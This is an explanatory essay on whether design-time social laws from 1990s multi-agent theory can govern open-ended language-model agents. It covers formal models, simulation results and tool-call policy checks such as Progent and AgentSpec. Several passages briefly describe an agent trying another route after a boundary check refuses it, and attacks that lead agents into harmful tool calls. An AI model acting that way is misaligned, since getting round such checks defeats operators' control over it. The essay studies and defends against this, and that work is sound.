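# Whether design-time social laws can govern open-ended language-model agents

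## What a social law is and what it assumes

A social law is a set of restrictions that a designer places on agents' actions before the agents start to act, so that each can reach its own goals without blocking the others. An agent here is anything that chooses its own actions in some environment, such as a warehouse robot, a self-driving car, or a program that places orders. Traffic rules are a familiar example: drivers give up a little freedom by keeping to one side of the road, but can then plan a journey without asking every oncoming driver where they intend to go.

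The theory of social laws dates from the early 1990s, when computer scientists wanted many robots to share a building without colliding. They had in mind robots whose possible movements an engineer could list in full. Agents built around language models have since come into wide use. They write free text and code, act through outside services and can reason about the rules they receive. Researchers disagree about whether rules fixed in advance can govern such agents. Some would extend the 1990s theory. Others would restrict what the agents can do through their tools, monitor and penalise them while they run, or build agents that learn the norms of whatever group they join. Much of this disagreement stems from the original theory's assumptions.

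### Keeping to the right

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) starts with a Stanford project that planned to fill a new building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed separately by members of the department. Robots in one building get in each other's way when their paths cross, when one removes an object that another needs, or when bottlenecks form.

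One extreme is to have a single programmer write every robot's behaviour and work out all the interactions beforehand. Shoham and Tennenholtz reject this because one person cannot be expected to control all the robots, and because the rest would need reprogramming whenever a robot joined or left. The opposite extreme is to let everyone program as they please and settle conflicts as they arise, through either a central supervisor or negotiation between the robots concerned. This fails because there are so many conflicts that the supervisor gets more requests than it can handle, or the robots have to negotiate at every step.

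Shoham and Tennenholtz place social laws on a scale. At one end, a single programmer controls all the robots, which amounts to a law that dictates everything. At the other, the robots are programmed without restriction, which amounts to an empty law. A convention that each robot keeps to the right of the path falls between the two. If all the robots follow it, they avoid head-on collisions without a supervisor or any messages.

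The main design question is how much to restrict the agents. Moses and Tennenholtz, in *Artificial Social Systems*, call this the problem of the golden mean. Each restriction takes options away from the agent it binds but makes the world more predictable for the others. In their example, if any car waiting at an intersection may pull out at any moment, no other car has a plan that is sure to get it across. If cars are forbidden to pull out in certain situations, such a plan exists. The designer needs enough restrictions to keep agents from foiling one another, but not so many that they have nothing useful left to do.

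The 1995 robots, which move on an *n* × *n* grid, show both sides of this. One traffic law makes every robot follow a fixed circuit through the whole grid. The robots never collide, but one may have to travel nearly the whole circuit to reach the next cell, so a trip can take on the order of *n*² steps. A more elaborate law lays a coarse network of one-way lanes over the grid, with priority rules at the junctions. It requires that the robots can sense their immediate neighbours and are few relative to the size of the grid. A trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid then takes about *t* + 2*n*, and the robots still choose their own routes and the order of their errands.

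### The model of 1995

Shoham and Tennenholtz then define a social law for agents in general, not just robots. At each step, every agent is in one state from a set *S* and takes one action from a set *A*, and all agents act simultaneously. Sentences in a formal language, such as "the agent is at a junction", are true or false of a state, and *s* ⊨ φ means that the sentence φ is true in state *s*.

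A social law *sl* is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. A constraint is a pair (*a*, φ), where *a* is an action and φ is the most general condition under which the law prohibits it. For example, the rule "Do not turn left at a junction when the light is red" pairs the action *turn left* with the condition *at a junction with a red light*.

The unusual step is to put the law inside the description of what actions do. Consider a car that turns left at an intersection. Someone who knows nothing about the other cars can predict only that the turn will end either in a new direction of travel or in a crash. Someone who knows exactly what every other car is doing can predict the outcome precisely, but nobody has that knowledge. Shoham and Tennenholtz take a middle course and predict the result of the turn *given the traffic rules in force*. Their transition function *T*(*s*,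 *a*, *sl*) returns the set of states in which an agent may find itself after it takes action *a* in state *s* under law *sl*. The set can have several members, since the other agents remain free within the law. The function must meet two conditions:

- If the law contains the pair (*a*, φ) and φ is true in *s*, then *T*(*s*, *a*, *sl*) = ∅, the empty set. A prohibited action leads nowhere.
- If one law is more restrictive than another, the set of possible next states under the stricter law lies within the set under the looser one. Tighter rules never make the outcome of a permitted action less certain.

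The designer next picks the focal states, which are the states that matter as starting points and destinations. For a delivery robot, these might be the loading bay and the offices. A legal plan is a rule that assigns a permitted action to every state. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan that is guaranteed to take it from one to the other, whatever the other agents do within the law. A plan that nearly always arrives does not count. A law that forbids all movement prevents every collision but is not useful, because agents cannot travel between focal states.

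### Two agents who want to change places

*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the definitions with a two-by-two grid. A blue agent starts in the northwest corner and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the southeast corner. A red agent starts in the southeast corner and earns 1 if it reaches the northwest. At each step, both agents move one cell north, south, east or west. If they land in the same cell, they are stuck there permanently with a reward of 0.

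Without a law, blue can set out east or south. If it goes east, red may go north, and they collide in the northeast cell. If it goes south, red may go west, and they collide in the southwest cell. Red also risks a collision whichever way it goes. So neither agent can guarantee itself more than 0, the worst possible outcome.

Now add a law that permits only clockwise moves. Blue goes east and then south; red goes west and then north. After one step they occupy the two corners that were empty, and after two steps each is where it wanted to be, with a reward of 1. In the 1995 notation this law has four constraints:

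| Action | The law prohibits it when the agent is |
|---|---|
| east | anywhere but the northwest cell |
| south | anywhere but the northeast cell |
| west | anywhere but the southeast cell |
| north | anywhere but the southwest cell |

The law allows exactly one move from each cell, so it is close to the dictatorial end of the scale. An anticlockwise law would work equally well, as Fernandez and colleagues point out, but both agents must follow the same law. If blue moves clockwise and red anticlockwise, they meet in the northeast cell on the first step.

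The guarantee in the example also depends on the designer having listed every action. Suppose the agents could also wait in place, and the designer had overlooked this fifth action. The four constraints would not forbid waiting, so red could legally wait in the southeast corner, and blue would have no plan that was sure to get it there. Red has no reason to wait, since its own reward is elsewhere, but the 1995 definition requires a plan that works whatever the others may legally do. Adding a constraint against waiting would restore the guarantee.

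### What the model takes for granted

The guarantee follows from the definitions, so it depends on the assumptions in them. The designer must know the states and the actions. In the 1995 model, the number of states is finite, the actions come from a given repertoire, and the transition function describes what each action does under each law. Shoham and Tennenholtz also assume that one can efficiently check whether a condition such as φ is true in a given state, which is easy for a condition like "the robot is in an even row".

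The agents all share the same states and actions and fall under the same constraints. Shoham and Tennenholtz say that they "have the same hardware", though their goals and plans may differ. Moses and Tennenholtz instead give each agent its own set of states and its own set of permitted actions in each state, and the law restricts each of these sets separately. Their version can handle a mixed population as long as the designer has a complete list of states and actions for every member. Tennenholtz and Madmon (2026), in *Artificial Social Intelligence*, observe that the old assumption of homogeneous rational agents no longer fits a world in which rule-based programs, trained game-players and language models interact. For the theory of social laws, the differences between these agents are a smaller problem than the fact that nobody has such lists for them.

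Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that each programmer follows the laws and can count on all the others to do so. The whole benefit of a law depends on this assumption, because an agent gains from the restrictions the law places on other agents. In the grid, a red agent that breaks the clockwise rule and goes north wrecks the plan of a blue agent that has kept the rule.

The designer computes the law once, before the system runs. This can take a lot of computation for large systems, but Shoham and Tennenholtz accept that because it need not be repeated unless the system's characteristics change.

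In their conclusion, they describe identical agents as a convenience that they meant to drop in later work. They list two assumptions as harder to relax. The first is that agents obey the law, and they ask, "How vulnerable is the society to rogue agents?" The second is that the law can be computed in advance. They call this infeasible in some cases, either because nobody knows the makeup of the agents beforehand or because that makeup changes over time. For such cases, they ask whether agents might arrive at a law by trial and error. More than thirty years later, Fernandez and colleagues extend the theory to actions with uncertain results but still assume that every agent obeys. They describe social laws in general as making no allowance for non-compliance.

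### What a language-model agent is

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes in text and produces more. It becomes an agent when an ordinary program carries out the actions specified in its output. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about these systems, says such an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, an OpenAI programming agent that works on the user's own computer. The program around the model first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read. It contains standing instructions, a list of available tools with descriptions, some facts about the computer, and the user's request. The model then returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command and report the output". After a tool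 call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

The agent's memory is largely this growing prompt. The surrounding program sends the conversation history back to the model with every query, and when the history nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, the program replaces it with a shorter version. Other designs add longer-lasting stores. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025), which compares these agents with the older tradition, describes agents that keep records of past attempts, build up libraries of skills and make new tools from what they have learned. The repertoire of such an agent can grow while it runs.

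An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take at a given moment. The robots had a handful of moves. Codex has a short list of tools, but one of them accepts any command for the computer's command line, so Codex can use it to read and delete files, install software, and write and run programs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises developers to have agents write and run code more, because its engineers report that agents handle many tools better by writing code that calls them than by calling each one directly. Free text widens the action space further, because a message to another agent is also an action, and its effect depends on how that agent interprets it.

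Only some systems that use a language model are open-ended in this way. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which the developer's code fixes the sequence of steps, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. A designer can list a workflow's steps in advance, but not those of an open-ended agent, whose action space includes free text, code or new tools. The 1995 model is therefore hard to apply to open-ended agents.

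### Three places for a rule

A designer who wants to keep such an agent from taking an action can put the rule in one of three places, which differ in what happens when the agent attempts that action.

A built-in restriction removes an action from those the agent can take. For example, an agent with no payment tool has no tool call that makes a payment. In the Codex configuration that Bolin prints, the web-search tool has outside web access switched off, so the agent can't use it to fetch a live page.

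With a boundary check, the agent can make the request, but a program inspects it and allows or refuses it. An ordering tool that rejects any purchase above a set price works this way. The sandbox in Codex, a confined environment with limits on file and network access, does something similar for commands. The model can write a command that would alter a protected file, but the attempt fails. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and that tools from outside servers have to supply their own safeguards.

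A stated rule is text that is in the agent's instructions or that its developers trained it on, and nothing outside the agent stops a violation. Codex, for instance, receives written instructions about when to ask the user for permission before it runs a command. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) gives a longer example, a chatbot prompt that forbids impersonation, misuse of private data and attempts to bypass safeguards. The prompt also tells the chatbot to be helpful and accurate. These are aims, and they do not fit the 1995 form because there is no particular action to pair with a condition.

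Older work on rules for artificial agents draws a related distinction between regimentation, which makes violations impossible by construction, and enforcement, which allows violations but detects and penalises them. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) presents this as a choice for system architects. Built-in restrictions and boundary checks are both forms of regimentation, while penalties are a form of enforcement that a designer can add to a stated rule.

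Of these arrangements, a built-in restriction fits the 1995 model most closely, because the forbidden action has no next state. A boundary check blocks the forbidden result, but the attempt still has a next state, because the refusal goes into the prompt and the language model may try another route to the same result on its next call. For example, if the web-search tool cannot reach the outside web, a command might, unless the sandbox blocks that too. A designer who wants to exclude an outcome therefore has to find every action that leads to it.

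### Whether a system prompt is a social law

A system prompt is the standing text that an operator places ahead of a conversation. Bădică and colleagues give an example that tells an assistant never to cause harm, always to respect users' privacy and to communicate politely, and they write that such a prompt "is effectively a set of social laws". If they are right, the theory of social laws covers stated rules like these.

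This is partly right. The operator writes the prompt before the agent runs, to limit what it will do among other agents, and a designer makes a social law at the same stage and for the same purpose. Shoham and Tennenholtz's original example also begins with a stated rule, addressed to programmers, who are people and could ignore it. But a programmer who accepts the keep-right rule writes a program that never steers left, so the rule is built into the robot's code. With a language-model agent, nobody programs the required behaviour, and the agent receives the rule as a sentence in its prompt.

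Suppose a social law forbids an agent to give out a customer's address without the customer's agreement. In the 1995 formal model, *T*(*s*, *a*, *sl*) = ∅ for that action whenever the customer has not agreed. If a prompt forbids the same thing, the agent can still make the tool call, the call still succeeds, and the address has been disclosed in the next state. The prompt changes how likely the agent is to take the action but not the action's effect.

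Bădică and colleagues' account of how such rules take effect offers a partial answer. They argue that training has already biased the model against harmful output, and that the model can check a request against its own instructions and decline. Both may well raise the rate of compliance, perhaps to a very high level. But a useful law needs a plan that succeeds in every run, and the chance of a run without a breach falls as the run gets longer. If an agent kept a rule on 99 per cent of the occasions when it mattered, independently each time, its chance of getting through a hundred such occasions without a breach would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The figures are only an illustration, but a hundred steps is an ordinary length for the loop that Bolin describes.

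The wording of system-prompt rules is a further difficulty, because the 1995 model needs conditions that can be checked against a state. Bădică and colleagues concede that it is practically impossible to know what "harm" or "privacy" means inside a language model. They also contrast such rules with the norms of older systems, which were external constraints that worked "much like the laws of physics in a simulated world". That contrast is hard to reconcile with the word "effectively". A system prompt resembles a social law in its purpose and timing, and it would be one if the agent always obeyed it and understood its words as the operator did. An operator who wants the 1995 guarantee for customers' addresses has to keep the addresses out of the agent's reach or put a check on every route to them, and the proof then does not depend on the prompt's sentence about privacy.

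## The case for extending the classical theory

Researchers who still work on social laws think a theorist can drop one assumption of the 1995 model, keep the others, and work out how much of the guarantee still holds. They do not claim that the model fits language-model agents as it stands. Fernandez and colleagues describe a series of such changes. In 2017 Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz turned the check that a law works into a problem that standard planning software can solve. Later papers extended the check to numerical quantities, to robots that move in continuous time, and to agents that replan when an action fails. These researchers want agents to plan without messages or a supervisor, as the Stanford robots did.

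### Different rules for different agents

Most work on aligning AI concerns a single model and the people who oversee it. Tennenholtz and Madmon argue that designers should instead design for the whole ecosystem, a population of agents with different technologies, goals and owners whose interaction determines the result. In one of their examples, several lenders share a pool of borrowers, and each uses a program that passes a standard test of fairness between groups. In experiments on real and synthetic loan data, the groups still fared unequally across the market. One cause is that the programs' decisions match more often for one group than for another, so a borrower from the first group who is rejected by one lender is more likely to be rejected by all of them. Tennenholtz and Madmon conclude that no firm can fix this alone.

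The loan market is good evidence that individually sound parts can produce a bad overall result, but it doesn't show whether a social law would fix the problem. To address that question, Tennenholtz and Madmon turn to what they call hybrid social laws, which give different rules to agents with different abilities. Their main example is a road that human drivers share with autonomous cars. They expect that societies made up entirely of diverse AI agents will need such laws too.

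This proposal draws on a traffic study by Kraicer, Haddad and colleagues, including Tennenholtz, *Towards Hybrid Traffic Laws for Mixed Flow of Human-Driven Vehicles* (2025). They simulated a road on which two lanes merge into one and only some vehicles may use the left lane for the last 500 metres before the merge. The traffic followed hourly counts from Ayalon Road in Tel Aviv, divided by 3, 2.5 or 2 to suit a smaller road. The team ran each setting ten times and measured the average delay per passenger, including time spent waiting to get onto the road.

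A lane for buses alone is often nearly empty. A lane for any car carrying at least three people did much better in the simulation, but human drivers can break such a rule with little risk of detection. The hybrid law therefore opens the lane to buses and to autonomous cars with enough passengers, because Kraicer and colleagues assume that autonomous cars obey. Every 60 seconds the system raises the required number of passengers by one if vehicles in the lane have slowed below a target speed, and lowers it by one if they are moving faster. This still counts as a design-time law, since the designer fixes the formula in advance and only its output changes.

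The table shows average delays in seconds at a target speed of 24 metres per second. The last column is for a more realistic model of Ayalon Road, in which five lanes narrow to three.

| Rule for the lane | Light demand | Medium demand | Heavy demand | Realistic road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses only | 622 | 5,238 | 12,509 | 1,153 |
| Hybrid law, 10% of vehicles autonomous | 73 | 2,862 | 9,705 | 1,027 |
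| Hybrid law, 30% autonomous | 204 | 3,934 | 11,296 | 1,084 |
| Hybrid law, 90% autonomous | 336 | 4,445 | 11,910 | 1,132 |

In light traffic with few autonomous cars, the self-adjusting law cut delay by 88 per cent. Human drivers also saved time, although in heavier traffic with many autonomous cars they were delayed somewhat more than with the bus lane. Opening the lane to every autonomous car gave a delay of 64 seconds when these cars made up 10 per cent of light traffic, but 814 seconds at 40 per cent, which is worse than the bus lane. A fixed minimum of two passengers gave 51 seconds at 40 per cent, against 254 for the self-adjusting law. A fixed law can therefore do better if the designer knows the mix of vehicles, but the self-adjusting law is safer otherwise.

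The results are weaker away from the simple road. On the realistic road, the largest gain in the table is 11 per cent, and when Kraicer and colleagues added a nearby junction, the best policy was to open the lane to everyone. The delays of about three hours under heavy demand come mostly from vehicles queuing to enter the simulation, so they are weak evidence about actual drivers. Tennenholtz and Madmon also cite the study as evidence that hybrid laws can maintain safety, but it measured only delay.

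Kraicer and colleagues gave the complicated, changing rule to the vehicles that would obey it exactly. On a platform where conventional programs work beside language-model agents, the conventional programs follow a changing threshold without fail. The language-model agent is closer to the human driver in this comparison, so a hybrid law built on the same principle would give it the simpler rule.

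### How much of its plan an agent keeps

Fernandez and colleagues relax the assumption that actions have certain results, and they ask how well a law works where the 1995 definition asked only whether it does. Their measure, α-robustness, rests on the idea that each agent should be able to plan as if it were alone:

1. Every agent has a default behaviour, usually doing nothing. Each agent assumes that the others will keep to their defaults and finds the plan with the highest expected reward.
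2. The expected reward of that plan is the agent's value *E*.
3. All the agents then act at once, each on a plan that would be best for it if it were alone.
4. The robustness α is the largest share such that every agent still collects at least α × *E*, whichever of their best plans the agents happen to choose.

Planning alone is much easier than planning for everyone. With ten agents and five actions each, an agent planning for everyone would face 5¹⁰ combinations at each step, nearly ten million, while one planning alone faces five. The agent that plans alone gives up the share 1 − α of what it could have earned if it were the only agent.

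The designer must then find α, and the difficulty is that an agent may have several equally good plans. Fernandez and colleagues begin by solving one Markov decision process for each agent. This is a standard model of choice under uncertainty, in which the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the action taken. The solution gives *E*, along with a list of the agent's best actions in every state. They then build a second decision process for each agent *i*. In it, an imaginary controller moves all the agents, choosing only from their lists of best actions, and tries to make agent *i* as badly off as possible. If agent *i* ends up with *F*ᵢ, then

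α = the smallest value of *F*ᵢ / *E*ᵢ over all agents.

Fernandez and colleagues prove that this value is exact. No higher α would be safe, because the controller's choices are a combination of plans that the agents could follow. If the designer can solve the first set of problems only approximately, listing every action that might be best still gives a safe lower bound on α.

Fernandez and colleagues test two agents on a grid with two rows and varying length. Each agent starts outside the grid and receives a penalty of 1 for every step and 100 for a collision. The definition assumes positive rewards, but a similar one covers penalties. Moves succeed with a probability that varies across tests, and an agent whose move fails slips into a neighbouring cell. When moves always succeed, two agents that travel in separate rows lose nothing, so α = 1. α is low when they have to swap opposite corners,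 because an agent crossing alone can change rows in any column for the same total penalty, and some combinations of these choices lead to a collision. A law that permits only clockwise movement and requires agents to change rows as late as possible leaves each agent a single best plan and brings α back to 1. When moves can fail, no setting reaches α = 1.

In a second set of tests, agents can move fast, at a cost of 1 and with a risk of slipping, or slowly, at a cost of 2 and with no risk. Fernandez and colleagues compared letting agents choose their speed with a law that everyone must go slowly. If fast moves could slip, the slow-speed law helped agents that travelled in opposite directions in separate rows, and made no difference when they travelled the same way. For agents that swapped corners under the clockwise law, it helped on short grids and hurt on long ones. Without the clockwise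 law, the slow-speed law only added cost.

A designer choosing between two laws therefore has to compare α × *E* for each. In an invented example, a strict law gives α = 0.9 and *E* = 10, while a looser law gives α = 0.5 and *E* = 16. The strict law guarantees each agent 9 and the looser one 8, so the strict law is better, even though an agent alone in the world would prefer the looser one. If the looser law raised *E* to 20, it would guarantee 10 and be the better law. In practice *E* differs from agent to agent, so agents may favour different laws, and Fernandez and colleagues leave the choice of law to the designer.

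These guarantees are weaker than those of 1995, which held in every run, because *E* and *F* are averages over many runs. An agent with α = 0.9 might lose a tenth of its reward in every run, or all of it in one run out of ten. The two may be equally acceptable for an agent that books meeting rooms, but for one that handles customers' addresses the worst runs matter most, and an average does not show them.

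### Forbidding no more than necessary

A law that works may still forbid too much. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, call a useful law minimal if no other useful law restricts the agents less while forbidding nothing new. In their example, robots move between stations on a ring. At each step a robot can move one station in either direction or stay, and two robots in the same station have collided. The simplest law makes every robot move clockwise at every step, which lets them all reach every station without collisions but leaves them no choice of movement.

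A better law uses the fact that each robot can see the two stations on either side of it:

- A robot may not stay where it is if the station directly behind it, in the anticlockwise direction, is occupied.
- A robot may move anticlockwise only if the two stations behind it are both free.

Moving clockwise is always legal, so every robot can still get anywhere. A robot with another directly behind it has to move on, so the one behind can move up, stay or go back without hitting it. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that this law is minimal: relaxing either rule would mean restricting clockwise movement to prevent collisions.

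Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's reason for preferring minimal laws applies directly to language-model agents. Designers cannot foresee how agents' goals and abilities will change, and a law that leaves more options open is more likely to suit the agents after the change. The second ring law has a drawback, since it requires robots to look around before they act. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore propose simplicity as a separate criterion, which favours laws that require little ability of agents. Finding minimal laws is also hard in general. Even deciding whether a single prohibition can be dropped without making the law fail is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

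The designer of an agent platform could use minimality to find unnecessary restrictions. For example, if agents edit a shared set of files and may write only in a fixed order of turns, a search for a minimal law might replace the turns with a rule that no agent writes to a file another agent has open, provided that every agent can see which files are open.

If the platform already has users, the designer may care more about how much a new law would disturb them. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Conservative Social Laws*, look for the law that achieves its objective with the least change to the existing system. Their simplest measure counts the moves the law forbids. They point out that this count can mislead, because forbidding one of several equivalent moves raises it but may change nothing the designer cares about.

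Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, turn the search for a small law into a well-studied problem about graphs. In their example, three factories each have to dump waste into a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. One law assigns each factory its own day and so bans six factory-day pairs. A smaller law bans only three pairs by keeping factory *a* from dumping on the first day, *b* on the second and *c* on the third. At most two factories can then lawfully dump on any day, so the fish survive.

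To find such laws in general, Shi and Naumov represent each possible action as a point and group the points that make up each prohibited outcome. A law is useful if it bans at least one action in every group, because agents who obey it then cannot produce a prohibited outcome. Graph theorists call such a set of banned points a vertex cover. Finding the smallest one is also NP-hard, but known algorithms quickly find a cover at most *k* times as large as the smallest, where *k* is the number of agents. Shi and Naumov show that no fast method is likely to improve much on this. With two agents, the resulting law bans at most twice as many actions as necessary, but with fifty agents the limit is fifty times as many, which is a very weak guarantee, although the actual law may do better.

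On an agent platform, the points would be tool calls. Suppose customer data can leak only if one agent exports the records and another posts them to a public site. The graph then shows that banning either call is enough to prevent the leak. The method can also weight the calls by value, so that it bans the less valuable one.

Shi and Naumov also define a weaker "gap-free" law, which permits some disasters but ensures that someone is responsible for each. If only factory *a*'s ban is in force, all three factories can lawfully dump on the second day. But *b* and *c* could each have dumped safely on the first day whatever the other did, so both are responsible for the dead fish. Such a law leaves the factories room to negotiate, and it suits a platform whose operator can accept an occasional failure but needs to know whom to hold responsible.

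### Laws that survive some disobedience

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), in *Robust Normative Systems*, describe compliance as one of the most important and most ignored issues for social laws. They note that an agent may break a law by accident, for example because a message fails to arrive. They study robustness in three ways, asking which agents' obedience is necessary or sufficient for the law to work, what proportion of the population has to obey, and, most generally, what logical formula describes the patterns of obedience under which the law works.

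Under the law with six bans, one factory can cheat on any day and the fish still live, because only one other factory dumps that day. Under the law with three bans, two factories may already be dumping, so a single cheat can kill the fish. The bans that looked unnecessary provided a margin of safety, so a designer who expects violations should be wary of cutting a law down to the minimum.

This tolerance matters a great deal for agents that follow a stated rule most of the time. If a hundred agents each keep a rule 99 per cent of the time, independently, a law that needs everyone's obedience usually fails, while a law that still works when any three agents break it succeeds about 98 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative, and the assumption of independence is doubtful, because a hundred copies of one language model with the same instructions may well misread them in the same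 way, and then nearly all of them would break the law at once. Knowing which agents must obey also helps the designer decide where to put boundary checks first.

### Language models as writers of formal rules

A social law needs conditions that a program can evaluate, but the people who run platforms write their rules in prose. Language models may be able to translate that prose into such conditions. In *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026) asked three models to turn written descriptions into the Run-Time Event Calculus, a formal language. A specification in this language takes a log of agents' actions and computes, for example, when a buyer was obliged to pay or when the chair of a vote was forbidden to close the ballot.

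Kouvaras and colleagues taught each model the formal language with a few worked examples, then gave it the list of possible actions and described the rules one at a time. They ran each model five times on each of seven applications, including negotiation, voting, formal argument, ship monitoring and clinical guidelines. The correct, handwritten specifications had between 9 and 32 rules. To score a generated specification, the researchers ran it on logs and compared the periods it computed with those from the handwritten version. They used the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a specification misses periods or reports false ones.

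In each of the six applications with log data, at least one model had a perfect or almost perfect F1 score. Claude Sonnet 4 scored perfectly on four and almost perfectly on a fifth, while GPT-5 scored perfectly on formal argument. The clinical guidelines application had no logs, but the generated rules nearly matched the handwritten ones in form. The models' mistakes were easy to overlook. Claude sometimes turned an "or" into an "and", so a concession in an argument took effect in far fewer cases than it should have. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the rule that clears old votes, so votes from one round could carry over into the next.

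All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such errors, but a designer would still have trouble finding those that remain. Kouvaras and colleagues could tell which model was right because they had handwritten specifications to compare with. A designer who uses a language model to avoid writing the rules by hand would have no such specifications. Their descriptions were also very precise. The description of voting, for example, lists each status a motion can have and the action that moves it from one to the next. To describe an instruction to respect users' privacy as precisely, someone would first have to decide which actions violate it.

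### What a designer must still supply

All of these extensions need a model of the environment. Fernandez and colleagues assume that the designer knows the chance of each result of each combination of actions, and each agent's rewards. Shi and Naumov assume a finite list of actions and a list of prohibited outcomes, and their agents act only once. Even in the translation work, people compiled the list of actions. Some platforms can meet these demands. An operator who runs a workflow with a dozen fixed tools on its own servers can write down what each tool does, and the extended theory already offers that operator more than the 1995 version did.

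Most of the extensions also assume obedience. Fernandez and colleagues also require every agent to follow a plan that would be best for it if it were alone. They say it would be simple to allow slightly worse plans by adding near-best actions to the controller's lists, and this would suit language-model agents better. Ågotnes and colleagues' work on robustness goes furthest in relaxing the assumption of obedience, but a law that works with three violators may still fail with four.

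The two requirements are connected because the designer can test a law only against violations in the model. If an agent can write a program that does something missing from its list of actions, the controller in the verification step never tries that program. The computed α may then be higher than the true value, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

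## The case for restricting agents at the tools they act through

Security researchers who work on language-model agents expect an agent to sometimes misread its instructions or fall for a trick, so they put the law in a program that stands between the agent and its tools. On this view, a law has to cover only the points at which the agent changes the world, not what the agent thinks or says, and the designer controls the tools at those points.

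Shi, He and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Progent* for checking tool calls. An agent affects the outside world only through these calls, and each call has a fixed form, a tool name followed by arguments such as numbers or strings, whereas the model's reasoning is free text. A customer can talk an agent into a refund in many ways, but each ends in a request to pay some amount to some card, so a designer who cannot list every conversation can still write a rule about the amount and the card.

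This is close to what Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted in 1995. They argued that laws "should be built into the action representation". Once the designer has fixed the law, the forbidden transitions drop out, and what remains is an ordinary system whose description no longer mentions laws. Shi and colleagues do much the same to a tool. They write *P*(*c*) for the version of a call *c* that policy *P* governs. If the policy permits the call, *P*(*c*) = *c* and the tool runs as usual. Otherwise *P*(*c*) is a fallback, such as an error message. The calls still open to the agent are

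*A*(*P*) = { *c* | *P*(*c*) = *c* }.

The two differ when an attempt fails, since an agent carries on after a blocked call. Because of this difference, Shi and colleagues had to correct the results of one benchmark task by hand. The task counted an attack as successful if the harmful call appeared anywhere in the agent's record, even if the policy had blocked it.

Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that a law against dropping litter requires agents who can recognise litter. With a check at the tool boundary, only the checking program has to recognise the forbidden case, and its designer can test that program directly.

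### A refund, step by step

Suppose a shop lets its customer-service agent make refunds of up to $100, only to the card that paid, and only once per order. A supervisor decides on larger amounts. The agent has a refund tool that takes an order number, an amount and a card. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, for example a refund of $80 on order 4417 to a particular card.
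2. The checking program intercepts the call before it reaches the payment system and reads the tool's name and the three arguments.
3. The program looks up the context in the shop's own records: which card paid for the order, how much, and whether the shop has already refunded it. It ignores the conversation, in which a customer could claim anything.
4. The program compares the call with the written policy, which returns *allow*, *refuse* or *ask a person*.
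5. An allowed call goes to the payment system. After a refusal, the agent receives a message with the reason. If the policy returns *ask*, the call waits for the supervisor.
6. The program logs the request and the decision. If money went out, it also marks the order as refunded, so that the next check can see this.

| Request | The shop's record | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $80 to the card that paid | paid $80, no refund yet | allow |
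| $80 to a different card | paid $80, no refund yet | refuse |
| $80 to the card that paid | paid $80, already refunded | refuse |
| $160 to the card that paid | paid $160, no refund yet | ask the supervisor |

In the 1995 form, a law has at most one constraint for each action, so the shop's conditions have to go into a single sentence joined by "or" (∨):

(refund(*o*, *m*, *k*), *k* ≠ card(*o*) ∨ refunded(*o*) ∨ (*m* > 100 ∧ ¬approved(*o*, *m*)))

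The law prohibits a refund of *m* dollars on order *o* to card *k* if *k* is not the card used for payment, if the order already has a refund, or if the amount is over $100 and the supervisor has not approved it. Actions in the 1995 model have no arguments, so each combination of order, amount and card is a separate action, and the formula is a pattern that produces one constraint for each. The model also has only two verdicts, permitted and prohibited, so the formula handles *ask* by making the supervisor's approval part of the state. A refund over $100 is prohibited until the supervisor approves it.

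This law has two gaps. A customer who paid $30 could receive $100, because the law doesn't compare the refund with the price. It also allows a refund of −$20, since −20 is not more than 100, and a payment system might treat a negative refund as a charge. The designer can close both gaps by adding *m* > paid(*o*) ∨ *m* ≤ 0 to the condition. Until then, the program would enforce the faulty law as written, and its log would show no violations.

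In a shop with several agents, two might request a refund on the same order at the same moment, and both checks would find no earlier refund. The formula does not prevent this, because agents in the 1995 model act simultaneously and the condition refers to the state before they act. A checking program can prevent it by handling the requests for each order one at a time. The shop's rule then governs the agents as a group, since what one may do depends on what another has just done.

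### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

A policy needs a default for calls that no rule covers, and Progent blocks them. Its checking procedure collects the rules for the tool being called and tries those that forbid calls before those that allow them. The first rule whose conditions match the arguments determines whether the call is allowed.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) takes the opposite default and allows any call that triggers no rule. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check, and a response, which may be to stop the agent, ask the user, take some other action or have the model re-examine its plan. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is any transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. The transfer to the son goes through immediately, while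 a transfer to a new colleague also called Bob has to wait for the user's confirmation.

The 1995 model also forbids only what is listed, so waiting, which had been overlooked, was legal in the two-by-two grid. By default, Progent blocks any action that nobody thought of, which is equivalent to adding a constraint that always prohibits it. This suits an agent that acquires new tools as it runs, because each new tool stays blocked until a rule allows it.

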